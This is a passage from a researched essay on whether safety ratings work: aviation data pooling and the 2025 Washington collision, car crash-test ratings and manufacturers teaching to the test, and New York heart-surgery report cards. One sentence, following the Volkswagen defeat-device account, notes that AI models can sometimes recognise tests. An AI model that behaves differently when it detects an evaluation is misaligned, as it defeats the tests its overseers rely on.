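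CAST aimed to reduce the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% within ten years. The FAA reports that the risk fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements* attributes the drop to CAST's safety enhancements, while the FAA credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

The FAA's version is more believable. GRA's figures imply that the risk had already fallen by about 70% between the decade ending in 1976 and the decade ending in 1986, long before CAST existed. Bozin credits the low number of American terrain accidents partly to complete radar coverage and a rule requiring ground-proximity warnings. Almost every American airline also took part in the pool, so there is no similar group outside it for comparison. And fatal crashes are so rare that a few can greatly change the percentage, which is also why GRA distrusted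 the rankings.

The timing is some evidence that CAST helped. The risk had barely changed between GRA's second and third decades, and the worldwide accident rate had also been flat for ten years when CAST's founders first met. The worldwide rate then began to fall again. CAST concentrated on the types of accident that killed the most people, and several of those have nearly disappeared in the United States. It seems reasonable to think pooling contributed a good deal, but the 83% figure doesn't measure how much.

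CAST then aimed to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. The last of those years began with a disaster.

### The Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with an Army helicopter while approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following a published route that ran beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the eastern shore of the Potomac River at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a plane landing on that runway, and even closer if the helicopter flew farther west or the plane came in low.

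The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, found many earlier warnings in its analysis, which Homendy (2026) presented to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. ASIAS held 85 pilot reports of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. A radar database contained 348 cases since 2018 in which a helicopter on one of two routes came within 500 feet of a plane. A third system, which scans air traffic for risky situations, recorded planes and helicopters within one nautical mile and 400 vertical feet of each other about 390 times a month.

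These organisations could each see only part of the picture:

- PSA belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its own pilots' reports and collision warnings, but had no access to the radar data.
- The Army didn't take part in ASIAS, although Bozin lists the Department of Defense among CAST's founding members. It also had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data. Nearly half of the helicopters on the route had exceeded its height limit at least once, according to Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.
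- Other helicopter operators mostly didn't know that they had been setting off collision warnings in airliners. When one of them found out, it changed its procedures.

The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to nearly all the data, so a lack of sharing can't explain why it missed the danger. Its reviewers looked at events one at a time and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. The scanning system generated 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. ASIAS could have used some of the same data on how close aircraft came to each other, but nobody there was actively monitoring it.

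Some controllers had recognized the danger. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a working group at the tower proposed moving or closing that part of the route, and it repeated the advice in later years. The FAA did not act on it. The group also asked for "hotspots" to be marked on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused because it said hotspots were for traffic on the ground.

People still feared looking bad even when reports were confidential. Controllers at the tower told investigators they felt comfortable using the confidential reporting system, but some air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist wouldn't talk to investigators until she had retired. Price, who led the board's work on safety data, said that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*.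 GRA had warned that publishing airlines' reports would discourage reporting, but at the FAA, concern about how a facility looked to people inside the organisation was apparently enough to do so.

The tower also had a false-alarm problem, much like the one ASIAS had helped fix in cockpits. Homendy cites an estimate that 81–87% of the alerts that warn controllers of a possible collision are nuisances. In the half hour before the crash, the alarm could be heard in the background of 18 of the controllers' transmissions.

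NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* puts most of the blame on the FAA for where it placed the helicopter route, for failing to review the available data and act on warnings, and for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. It lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor. Better sharing might have alerted the Army and PSA to the risk, but someone would still have had to move the route.

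GRA cited a 1990 FAA analysis that found no significant link between near misses and midair collisions. That is a good reason not to rank airlines by their near misses, but hundreds of them in one place still shouldn't be ignored, because they can reveal a badly designed route.

The board has now recommended that the FAA define a "close proximity encounter" and publish a database of where these encounters happen. Radar can supply the data without anyone having to report a mistake, and a list of places doesn't rank airlines, so the usual objections to publication are much weaker. The board also wants the FAA to tell operators promptly when their aircraft have been involved in a close call.

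CAST is now part of a larger body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST). USAST's *Welcome to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team* explains that the new structure combines CAST with ASIAS and the separate safety teams for helicopters, drones and private flying. USAST has a national registry of safety issues and hopes to shorten the time between noticing a hazard and dealing with it. Bringing helicopters and airlines together addresses one of the gaps at Washington. But only people with clearance can see the shared information in the registry, and the safety enhancements are still voluntary.

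### The 737 MAX and the rules around the pool

The Washington collision involved a hazard that built up over years of ordinary flights, whereas Boeing's 737 MAX had a design fault. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving it false readings. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees.

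Airlines' pooled data could hardly have revealed the problem with MCAS before the first crash. The aircraft had been in service for less than 18 months, and the people who knew most about MCAS worked for Boeing. Boeing had helped to found the group that became CAST, so joining a pool evidently doesn't ensure that a company shares what others most need to know.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. The authorities had evidence of a serious danger and did too little about it, as at Washington.

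Older institutions do several things that pooling can't. Certification sets minimum safety standards for everyone, including airlines that ignore the pool's advice. The FAA also required every scheduled airline to have a formal system for finding and managing hazards by March 2018, and it can shut down an airline that won't comply with the law. Safety depends heavily on this oversight. For example, weak certification let the 737 MAX enter service with a dangerous design.

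Public accident investigators find what a pool has missed. The NTSB compared the Washington databases, questioned the FAA's managers at a public hearing and published its conclusions. The FAA repeatedly failed to give the board information it had requested, even after agreeing to do so. A pool investigated only by its own members would have had more trouble exposing a failure by one of its most important members.

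Liability gives companies a financial reason to invest in safety even when customers don't notice the difference. Passengers soon return after a crash, so compensation and insurance probably account for much of what an accident costs an airline. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA about MCAS.

American aviation had certification, public investigation and liability long before it had ASIAS or CAST. Its record is therefore evidence about pooling added to strong outside controls, and can't show how well pooling would work without them.

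## Did crash-test ratings make cars safer?

Crash-test ratings very probably made cars safer for their occupants, though nobody can say how much of the improvement they caused. In real head-on collisions, drivers of cars that did well in the tests die less often than drivers of similar cars that did badly. Manufacturers redesigned their cars after each new test, but some improved only what the testers measured. For a few years, several popular models protected the driver well and the front passenger badly.

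Cars are much easier to rate for safety than airlines. A laboratory can crash a new car on purpose, but airline crashes are so rare that an airline's record provides little evidence of how safe it is.

### From a crash to a star

NHTSA began its tests with 1979 models. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, describes the original frontal test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 35 mph with belted dummies in the front seats. Sensors measure the force on each dummy's head, the deceleration of its chest in g (multiples of gravity) and the load on its thigh bones. The federal safety standard limited the same readings in a 30 mph test. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the rating test involves about 36% more energy than the legal one.

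NHTSA at first published the crash dummies' raw readings, then introduced star ratings for 1994 models. *The New Car Assessment Program* (1995) explains that the stars were based on curves that convert each reading into a probability of serious injury. Car Safety Dance's *How do cars get their NHTSA star rating* (2011) works through the old formula for a 2010 Mercedes E-Class. The driver dummy's head reading implied a 5% risk of serious injury, and its chest reading 9%. The chance of at least one of these injuries was 5% + (95% × 9%), or about 13.5%, which earned four stars.

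The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, began crash tests in 1995. Its original test ran a car at 40 mph into a barrier that covered 40% of the car's width, on the driver's side. Because less of the front end absorbs the crash, this test is harder on the car's structure than NHTSA's full-width test, which is harder on the belts and airbags. IIHS's *About our tests* explains that engineers rate a car good, acceptable, marginal or poor by looking at how far the wreckage pushed into the cabin, what the dummy's sensors recorded and how the dummy moved. Movement matters because a near miss for the dummy could be an injury for a taller person. Technicians also put greasepaint on the dummy's head and knees to see what they hit.

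Euro NCAP, which is backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published its first results in 1997, rating protection for adults and pedestrians. In 2009 it merged its separate ratings into one, which also covers children and crash-prevention technology. A car that does badly in one area can't earn five stars by doing very well in another.

All three programmes rate cars that must also meet legal minimums, but Europe's minimum was very low at first. Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues (2016) report in *The European New Car Assessment Programme* that European law then required only one full-scale crash test, which was meant to stop the steering column from being driven into the cabin. Realistic legal tests of frontal and side impacts followed in October 1998. Euro NCAP had based its own tests on the same procedures and made some of them harder.

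### How manufacturers responded

Euro NCAP's first batch was seven small cars, rated out of four stars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars, four other models earned two, and the Rover 100 earned one, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Manufacturers attacked the tests, claiming that no car could get four stars and that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass, according to The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Five months after the first batch, the Volvo S40 was the only one of 13 family cars to get four stars.

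Van Ratingen and colleagues, most of whom worked for Euro NCAP or its member organisations, cite the S40 as a sign of how quickly manufacturers can respond. But Volvo must have designed most of that car before the first results came out, so it is better evidence that the industry was wrong about what was possible. Manufacturers responded over the next few years, as new models replaced the ones that had done badly. In 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car with five stars, and by 2007 so many cars had five stars for adult protection that the rating no longer separated them well.

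American cars improved in a similar way. Fewer than a quarter of 1979 models met the legal injury limits at NHTSA's higher test speed, compared with over 60% of the 1986–91 models. When IIHS began its offset test, about half of vehicles were rated marginal or poor, but virtually all have been rated good since the 2013 model year, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. When IIHS introduced a side test in 2003, only about one in five vehicles did well, but nearly all eventually did.

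There is weaker evidence that the ratings affected sales. According to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*, the Rover 100's sales collapsed after its one-star result, and Rover withdrew the car about six months after the result. Its two-star rivals stayed on the market. In the United States, IIHS surveyed dealers after it announced results from a new test. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* reports that, from the week before the announcement to the week after, sales rose 41% for the well-rated Volvo S60 and 14% for the Subaru Forester. Sales of the Jeep Patriot, which had a poor rating, fell only 2%.

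These numbers are dealers' own reports to the organisation that issued the ratings. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013) questioned managers for its Subaru and Jeep survey at least a month after the announcement. Comparing two weeks also can't show whether the increase in customers lasted. Still, manufacturers had a reason to seek stars as long as they believed stars sold cars, and several soon put theirs in advertisements.

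Carmakers were much slower to protect people outside the car. The European Commission called the industry's response to Euro NCAP's pedestrian ratings "very poor" when only one car had earned four stars for pedestrian protection and fewer than 7% had earned three. A softer bonnet mainly protects strangers, so the car's buyer gains little from it. Scores improved after 2009, when pedestrian protection began to count towards the overall star rating and the European Union adopted a new law on it. Buyers who wanted five stars then also had to pay for some pedestrian protection.

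Better scores seem to reflect less harm. Van Ratingen and colleagues cite an analysis of German accidents from 2009 to 2011, in which an injured pedestrian's chance of dying was 0.58% if hit by a car that scored 5 points in the pedestrian tests and 0.37% if hit by one that scored 22.

### Do drivers of better-rated cars survive more often?

Ordinary death rates can't be used to tell whether crash-test ratings made cars safer, because some cars attract more dangerous drivers. Among 1985–87 models, the Chevrolet Corvette had 520 deaths a year per million registered cars and the Volvo 740/760 had 60. The Corvette's rate was nearly nine times as high, but the car wasn't that much worse at protecting people in a crash. Even after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the size of the car, the Chevrolet Nova had a death rate about a third higher than the Toyota Corolla's, although they were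 essentially the same car.

Kahane, who worked at NHTSA, avoided this problem by studying head-on collisions between two cars. Who survives such a crash depends mainly on the weights of the cars, the age and sex of the drivers, and how well each car protects its occupants. Which driver was drunk or speeding hardly matters once the cars collide. Kahane found 396 fatal head-on collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and NHTSA had tested both models or very similar ones.

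In 125 of these collisions, one car's dummy had recorded more than 56 g at the chest in the NHTSA test and the other car's had recorded 56 g or less. Given the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes, Kahane expected 68.2 deaths among drivers of the cars with the worse readings, but 80 died, which is 17% more. Among drivers of the other cars, he expected 77.6 deaths and 74 died, which is 5% fewer. Relative to what he expected, the risk of death was therefore 19% lower in the cars with better readings. When Kahane combined the head, chest and leg readings, the difference was 20–25%.

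Kahane chose 56 g because it separated the two groups especially well, which probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, but other dividing lines also gave statistically significant results. Kahane found no significant difference between cars with excellent scores and cars with average ones, so a buyer could use the ratings to avoid a dangerous car but not to find the safest one.

Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, did a similar study of IIHS's offset ratings. In head-on crashes between similar vehicles, the odds that the driver died were 74% lower in a vehicle with a good rating than in one with a poor rating. The estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 28% to 91%. Across all crashes between two rated vehicles, the odds were 34% lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. IIHS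 now gives a figure of 46% for head-on crashes, based on 14 years of data. That is within Farmer's confidence interval.

IIHS (2025) lists results for its other tests as well:

| Test | Type of real crash | Lower risk with a good rating than with a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| Original offset frontal test | Head-on, with a similar vehicle | 46% (death) |
| Original side test | Left side | 70% (death) |
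| Roof strength | Rollover | 34% (death or serious injury) |
| Small overlap, driver's side | Any frontal crash | 12% (death) |

The 12% figure is low partly because it covers every kind of frontal crash, including many that don't resemble the test. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* compared driver deaths with the number of drivers in police-reported crashes. Vehicles rated acceptable did almost as well as those rated good, at 11%.

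Most of this evidence comes from the organisations that run the tests, so outside checks matter. *Highway Safety*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, questioned whether NHTSA would get the same result if it crashed the same model twice, but found a significant link between NHTSA's scores and deaths. *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk*, by Harless and Hoffer, found that earlier studies of crashes resembling the laboratory test usually showed that the ratings predicted deaths, while studies of other crashes found little or inconsistent support. Its own results supported the tests for cars but not for trucks.

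A good rating probably means better protection in the kind of crash the test simulates, and a smaller, less certain benefit in other kinds.

### Ratings, laws and better technology

Even if well-rated cars are safer, manufacturers might have built them without the ratings. Kahane calculated that the risk to belted drivers in head-on collisions fell by 24% between the 1979–82 models and the 1987–91 models, while test scores also improved. But during those years the federal government also began to require protection that worked without the occupant doing anything, such as airbags or automatic belts. Kahane says the study can't show how much of the improvement NHTSA's ratings caused.

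In *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, Ward credits Europe's 1998 legal standards with halving deaths among vehicle occupants, but the European Commission said in 2000 that Euro NCAP had become the most important mechanism for making vehicles safer. The law and the ratings took effect within two years of each other and used closely related tests, so in Europe, too, we can't tell from the fall in deaths which did more.

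The spread of equipment that no law required is better evidence that the ratings had an effect. Head airbags that drop down beside the windows spread across the European market after Euro NCAP gave more weight to a test in which a car slides sideways into a pole. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, and seat-belt reminders also became normal in the cars it tested before either was compulsory. Technical progress made this equipment possible and cheaper, but manufacturers could still have sold it as an expensive option.

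The most convincing evidence comes from a flaw in an IIHS test. For about five years, IIHS rated only one side of a car, while the law and the available technology were the same for both sides.

### The untested side

By the late 2000s, most new cars did well in the existing frontal tests, and IIHS looked at which frontal crashes were still seriously injuring people who wore seat belts. Only 6% of the occupants in its sample had been in full-width impacts like the one in NHTSA's test, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes*. Many had been in crashes involving just the corner of the car.

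Crashes at the outer edge of a car's front end are dangerous because the parts designed to crumple are mostly in the middle half. If a tree or another car hits outside them, the force goes into the front wheel and can push it back into the footwell. In 2012 IIHS added a "small overlap" test for such crashes, in which only the outer 25% of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

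IIHS then took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results:

| Model | Passenger-side result | Damage to the cabin, compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly worse |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially worse |
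| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Up to 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially worse |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Up to 13 inches more intrusion |

The RAV4's passenger door opened in the crash, and the pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that these two models were built differently on each side. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side. Dealers had reported higher sales of some models, including the Forester, after they did well in the original test. The Forester's new owners could not have known that the rating applied only to the driver's seat.

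Some of the differences were not the manufacturer's choice. The brackets that hold the steering wheel and pedals also strengthen the driver's side a little, and the small gaps in the Tucson and CR-V could have been normal variation between tests. The Encore missed a good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The other four of the seven models had a large structural gap, but the sample covered only one class of vehicle.

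For those four, it's hard to explain the gap except by the rating, since general progress in engineering would have helped both sides. IIHS also ran its older 40% test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. It pointed out that countries that drive on the left run that test on the right side of the car, so manufacturers selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. But only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it ran it only on the left.

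This is teaching to the test, as the multitask model would predict, but the improvements on the driver's side were real. IIHS had itself encouraged manufacturers to start there if that let them upgrade more vehicles quickly. Every car has a driver, and many have no front passenger. But more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in American frontal crashes in 2014, so leaving their side alone would have been a serious mistake.

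IIHS began to rate the passenger's side in 2017, with a second dummy in the passenger seat, and required a good or acceptable result for its top award in 2018. In April that year, five of another seven small SUVs earned a good passenger-side rating, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018). Most vehicles now earn a good rating, and since 2024 IIHS has given one small overlap rating that covers both sides.

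Euro NCAP had already dealt with a smaller version of the problem. Its dummies always sat in the same position, so their knees hit the same parts of the dashboard. Manufacturers removed hard objects from those spots but often left them elsewhere, particularly around the steering column, although real people's knees could hit those too. Euro NCAP's inspectors therefore examine the whole area that knees can reach and deduct points for hazards the dummies didn't hit.

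### Cheaper versions for other markets

A manufacturer can also build a safer car for buyers who see the rating and a less safe one for buyers who don't. Euro NCAP originally tested the best-selling version of each model. As a result, according to Van Ratingen and colleagues, some buyers, often in central, eastern and south-eastern Europe, were offered versions with less equipment. In 2007 Euro NCAP began requiring manufacturers to fit the relevant safety equipment to a minimum share of the cars they sold across the EU, and it raised that share to 100% by 2012.

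The gaps were larger outside Europe. In 2014 Global NCAP, which supports crash-test programmes around the world, published its first tests of small cars sold in India. India's basic Volkswagen Polo had no airbags and received no stars for adult protection. A version with two airbags received four stars, and Volkswagen withdrew the version without them. Latin NCAP gave no stars to the Nissan Tsuru, an early-1990s design that Nissan still sold in Mexico. In 2016 Global NCAP, Latin NCAP and IIHS crashed a Tsuru head-on into a Nissan Versa built for the United States. The dummy readings indicated that the Tsuru's driver would probably have died and the Versa's would have survived. Nissan stopped making the Tsuru the following year.

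The absence of ratings can't explain the whole difference, because India and Mexico also had weaker legal standards than Europe or the United States at the time, and many of their buyers had less money to spend. But Volkswagen already knew how to make a four-star Polo, and it stopped selling the zero-star version only when someone published its crash-test result.

### Why crash tests are hard to cheat

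Volkswagen was also responsible for the car industry's most notorious case of cheating on a test, though the test measured pollution. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing a "defeat device", software that used signals such as speed and steering to detect when a diesel car was undergoing an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust gases during ordinary driving. AI models can sometimes recognise tests too, as a later section discusses.

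A steel door pillar can't do anything like this, because it bends the same way whether it hits a laboratory barrier or a tree. A manufacturer that wants a better result therefore generally has to build a stronger car. IIHS also buys the cars for its regular tests from dealers, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to supply a specially strengthened one. Euro NCAP is less independent of the industry, because manufacturers sponsor many of the tests of their own cars.

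Researchers also know a lot about how the measurements relate to injury. They can compare dummy readings with what happens to people in thousands of real crashes each year, and drop or replace a test that predicts injuries poorly. IIHS, for instance, left thigh-bone readings out of its updated side test because the sensor was unreliable in the more violent crash.

Modern cars make this harder because much of their safety equipment, such as automatic braking and speed-limit warnings, depends on software. Since 2026, Euro NCAP has checked how accurately cars identify speed limits on public roads as well as on a test track. In Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026), the BMW iX3 correctly identified 86% of speed-limit changes over 2,000 km in four countries, and the Zeekr 7GT identified 79% over a similar distance in two countries. Long drives on ordinary roads give manufacturers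 fewer chances to tune the software for one known course.

### Keeping the tests hard

If a rating succeeds, almost every car eventually gets top marks, and the rating is no longer useful for comparing them. Euro NCAP had reached this point by 2007, and the media were losing interest in its results. NHTSA gave a similar reason for the tougher star ratings it introduced with 2011 models. IIHS has retired its roof-strength and head-restraint tests, as well as the original versions of its offset and side tests.

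The replacement tests cover people the old tests had neglected. The new side test uses a heavier and faster barrier that delivers 82% more energy, because most deaths in well-rated cars were happening in side crashes more severe than the old test. The new offset test adds a small dummy in the back seat, where protection had fallen behind the front. Updating the tests in this way is probably the best defence against manufacturers designing cars only to do well on the test. They can still build for the current test, but a manufacturer that expects testers to look at the back seat or the passenger's side next has some reason to improve those early.

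IIHS's annual awards show how quickly carmakers catch up with stricter requirements. Tougher rules on back-seat protection cut the number of winners from 71 to 48 in early 2025, according to Autobody News' *Tougher IIHS Criteria Slash 2025 Safety Award Winners*. IIHS raised the requirements again for 2026, and 63 models had qualified by March. In January 2026 it also introduced a test for neck injuries in rear-end crashes, and only four of the first 18 small SUVs tested earned a good rating.

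In 2026, Euro NCAP made the biggest changes to its ratings since 2009. It now gives separate scores for safe driving, avoiding a crash, protecting people in one and helping rescuers afterwards, and a car must reach a minimum score in each to earn its stars. Frontal tests cover a wider range of body sizes, and simulations supplement the physical crashes. Euro NCAP (2025) plans to update the tests every three years. A BMW and a Zeekr were the first two cars rated under the new rules, and both got five stars, so the tests may be less demanding for the best manufacturers than the size of the changes suggests.

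Frequent revision makes it harder to compare old cars with new ones, since five stars from 2010 and five stars from 2026 mean different things. It also requires testers who can change the rules without waiting for the industry to be ready. NHTSA had planned to add a rating for pedestrian protection and four driver-assistance technologies, including automatic braking for pedestrians, for 2026 models. In September 2025 it postponed the changes by a year. Claims Journal (2025) reports that a group representing nearly all major carmakers had complained that NHTSA hadn't published the procedures for the pedestrian crash tests. Manufacturers need to know how a test works before they can design for it, but the delay also gave them another year in which an American five-star rating didn't depend on pedestrian safety.

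## Did public hospital report cards make patients safer?

Deaths after heart bypass surgery fell quickly in New York once the state began publishing each hospital's death rate, but researchers have never agreed on how much publication contributed. Some hospitals with bad results found and fixed problems, but some surgeons turned away very ill patients. A large study found that sicker heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania fared worse in the first years of the report cards.

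Crash tests can use the same dummy in every car, but hospitals treat different patients. If a hospital takes the hardest cases, more of its patients will die, however good its surgeons are. Deaths after surgery are at least far more common than airline crashes. In New York, about one in 64 bypass patients in 2015 died in hospital or within 30 days of the operation.

### From hospitals to surgeons

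In bypass surgery, a surgeon uses a vein or artery from elsewhere in the patient's body to carry blood around a blockage in the heart's arteries. New York's health department noticed in the late 1980s that death rates after heart surgery differed widely between hospitals. It began collecting detailed records of every bypass operation in 1989 and published the first year's results for each hospital in December 1990.

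The department didn't intend to name surgeons. Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996) helped run the programme and defend it in *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*, but they thought most surgeons did too few operations a year for their death rates to mean much. The newspaper Newsday sued for the surgeons' figures, won, and printed them in December 1991. Doctors were furious, and the committee of heart specialists that advised the department voted overwhelmingly to recommend that hospitals hide surgeons' identities in the data they submitted.

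In 1992 the two sides agreed that the department would name only surgeons who had done at least 200 operations at one hospital over three years. Chance can still greatly affect a surgeon's death rate over 200 operations. At the state's 1989 death rate of about 3.5%, an average surgeon would expect to lose seven of 200 patients, but would have nearly a 10% chance of losing 11 or more and an 8% chance of losing three or fewer. Pennsylvania published its own figures for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

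### Adjusting for sicker patients

To make the comparison fairer, both states used risk adjustment, which corrects a hospital's results for how ill its patients were. New York's hospitals report roughly 40 facts about each patient, such as age and kidney failure. A statistical model based on all the state's patients then estimates each person's chance of dying. If a hospital operated on three people whose chances were 0.5%, 1% and 6%, its expected death rate would be the average, 2.5%.

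The hospital's risk-adjusted rate is

observed death rate ÷ expected death rate × statewide death rate

The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) lists 38 hospitals that did bypass surgery in 2015, when the statewide rate was 1.56%. Four of them show how the formula works:

| Hospital | Patients | Deaths | Observed | Expected | Risk-adjusted | 95% confidence interval |
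|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewYork-Presbyterian, Columbia | 387 | 8 | 2.07% | 2.06% | 1.56% | 0.67–3.08% |
| Buffalo General | 474 | 10 | 2.11% | 1.25% | 2.62% | 1.26–4.82% |
| NewYork-Presbyterian, Queens | 117 | 0 | 0% | 0.83% | 0% | 0–5.88% |
| University Hospital, Brooklyn | 36 | 6 | 16.67% | 2.06% | 12.60% | 4.60–27.43% |

Columbia and Buffalo General lost almost the same share of their patients. But Columbia's patients were much sicker, and about as many died as the model predicted, so its adjusted rate equals the state average. At Buffalo General, the model predicted about six deaths and there were ten. Dividing its actual death rate (2.11%) by its predicted rate (1.25%) and multiplying by the state average (1.56%) gives an adjusted rate of roughly 2.6%.

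Buffalo General's confidence interval includes the state average, so its extra deaths may have been bad luck. The Queens hospital had no deaths, but a hospital of average quality with the same patients would have had a 38% chance of also having none. Only the Brooklyn hospital differed significantly from the average, and it was worse. The table gave patients a reason to avoid that hospital, which did 36 of these operations in a year, but very little help in choosing among the other 37 hospitals.

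About 25 of the 130 deaths in 2015 came after the patient had left hospital. The state finds these deaths in official death records, because registries that don't check such records often miss them, as the title of *Out-of-Hospital 30-day Deaths After Cardiac Surgery Are Often Underreported* suggests.

### A 41% fall in deaths

Hannan and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, studied all 57,187 patients in the state who had bypass surgery alone from 1989 to 1992. The death rate fell 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%, and the risk-adjusted rate fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. They concluded that the programme had played a significant part in the decline.

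About half of the 41% fall in risk-adjusted deaths depends on patients having been sicker in 1992 than in 1989. Hospitals had a reason to make patients look sicker, because each extra condition they recorded raised their expected death rate. In 1995 Green and Wintfeld reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that New York's hospitals were recording several conditions much more often than before, including chronic lung disease more than twice as often. Some of the increase could have come from better record-keeping rather than gaming, but both would exaggerate the fall.

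Chassin and colleagues replied that the state audited the data. In 1989, and every year from 1992, auditors compared a sample of hospitals' submissions with patients' medical records. They found no significant difference between the expected death rates calculated from each. This is good evidence that hospitals weren't inventing illnesses on the forms, but weaker evidence that doctors hadn't started noting more conditions in the medical records themselves.

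Deaths after bypass surgery were also falling in states that published no report cards. *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes* summarises a study by Peterson and colleagues of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance for older Americans. The study found that deaths fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally. The report cards may have helped, but the national decline suggests that New York would have had a good part of the improvement without them. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali and colleagues, 1997) compared New York with Massachusetts, which had no report cards, and found no significant difference between the two states' declines from 1990 to 1992.

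Another possibility is that New York's riskiest patients went elsewhere for surgery. In 1996 Omoigui and colleagues reported that a larger share of high-risk patients left the state for surgery after the report cards came out, many of them for the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. Peterson's group checked the Medicare records and found no such increase, and no sign that high-risk patients had become less likely to get surgery. The Medicare evidence is broader, and a rise in New Yorkers at one famous hospital might reflect its growing reputation. But the Medicare evidence covers only older patients.

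### The patients who had no operation

A death rate after surgery doesn't count the patients a surgeon declined to operate on. Suppose 100 people need a bypass. Ninety have a 2% chance of dying in surgery and ten have a 20% chance, so if surgeons operate on them all, 3.8 will die on average. If the surgeons turn away the ten sickest, their death rate falls from 3.8% to 2%, although their operating hasn't improved. If those ten have a 30% chance of dying without surgery, average deaths among the 100 people rise from 3.8 to 4.8.

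Risk adjustment should remove most of the temptation to avoid very ill patients, since they raise a surgeon's expected death rate too. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why some would remain. First, a surgeon who examines a patient learns things that aren't in the state's model. If the model puts the risk of death at 10% and the surgeon can see that it is closer to 20%, operating will probably make the surgeon's score worse. Second, even when the model is right on average, a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few lucky survivals don't improve it as much. Third, weak surgeons can hide their lack of skill by avoiding difficult cases, because their results with healthy patients look nearly as good as anyone's.

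In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Of the cardiologists who refer patients to them, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Dranove and colleagues investigated what happened to those patients by starting with people over 65 admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. These patients almost always stay at the hospital they first reach, so surgeons can't easily choose who is in the group. The study used Medicare records of about 1.8 million heart attack patients and nearly a million bypass patients from 1987 to 1994. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in every other state, and judged how ill patients had been by their hospital spending in the previous year.

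Spending on patients' earlier care is a sign of how sick they already were. Between 1990 and 1994, it rose by 8% to 9% among heart attack patients, both in New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, and in the rest of the country. Among bypass patients, it fell by 7% in those two states and hardly changed elsewhere. So surgeons in the two states had shifted towards operating on healthier patients, though heart attack patients in general had not become healthier.

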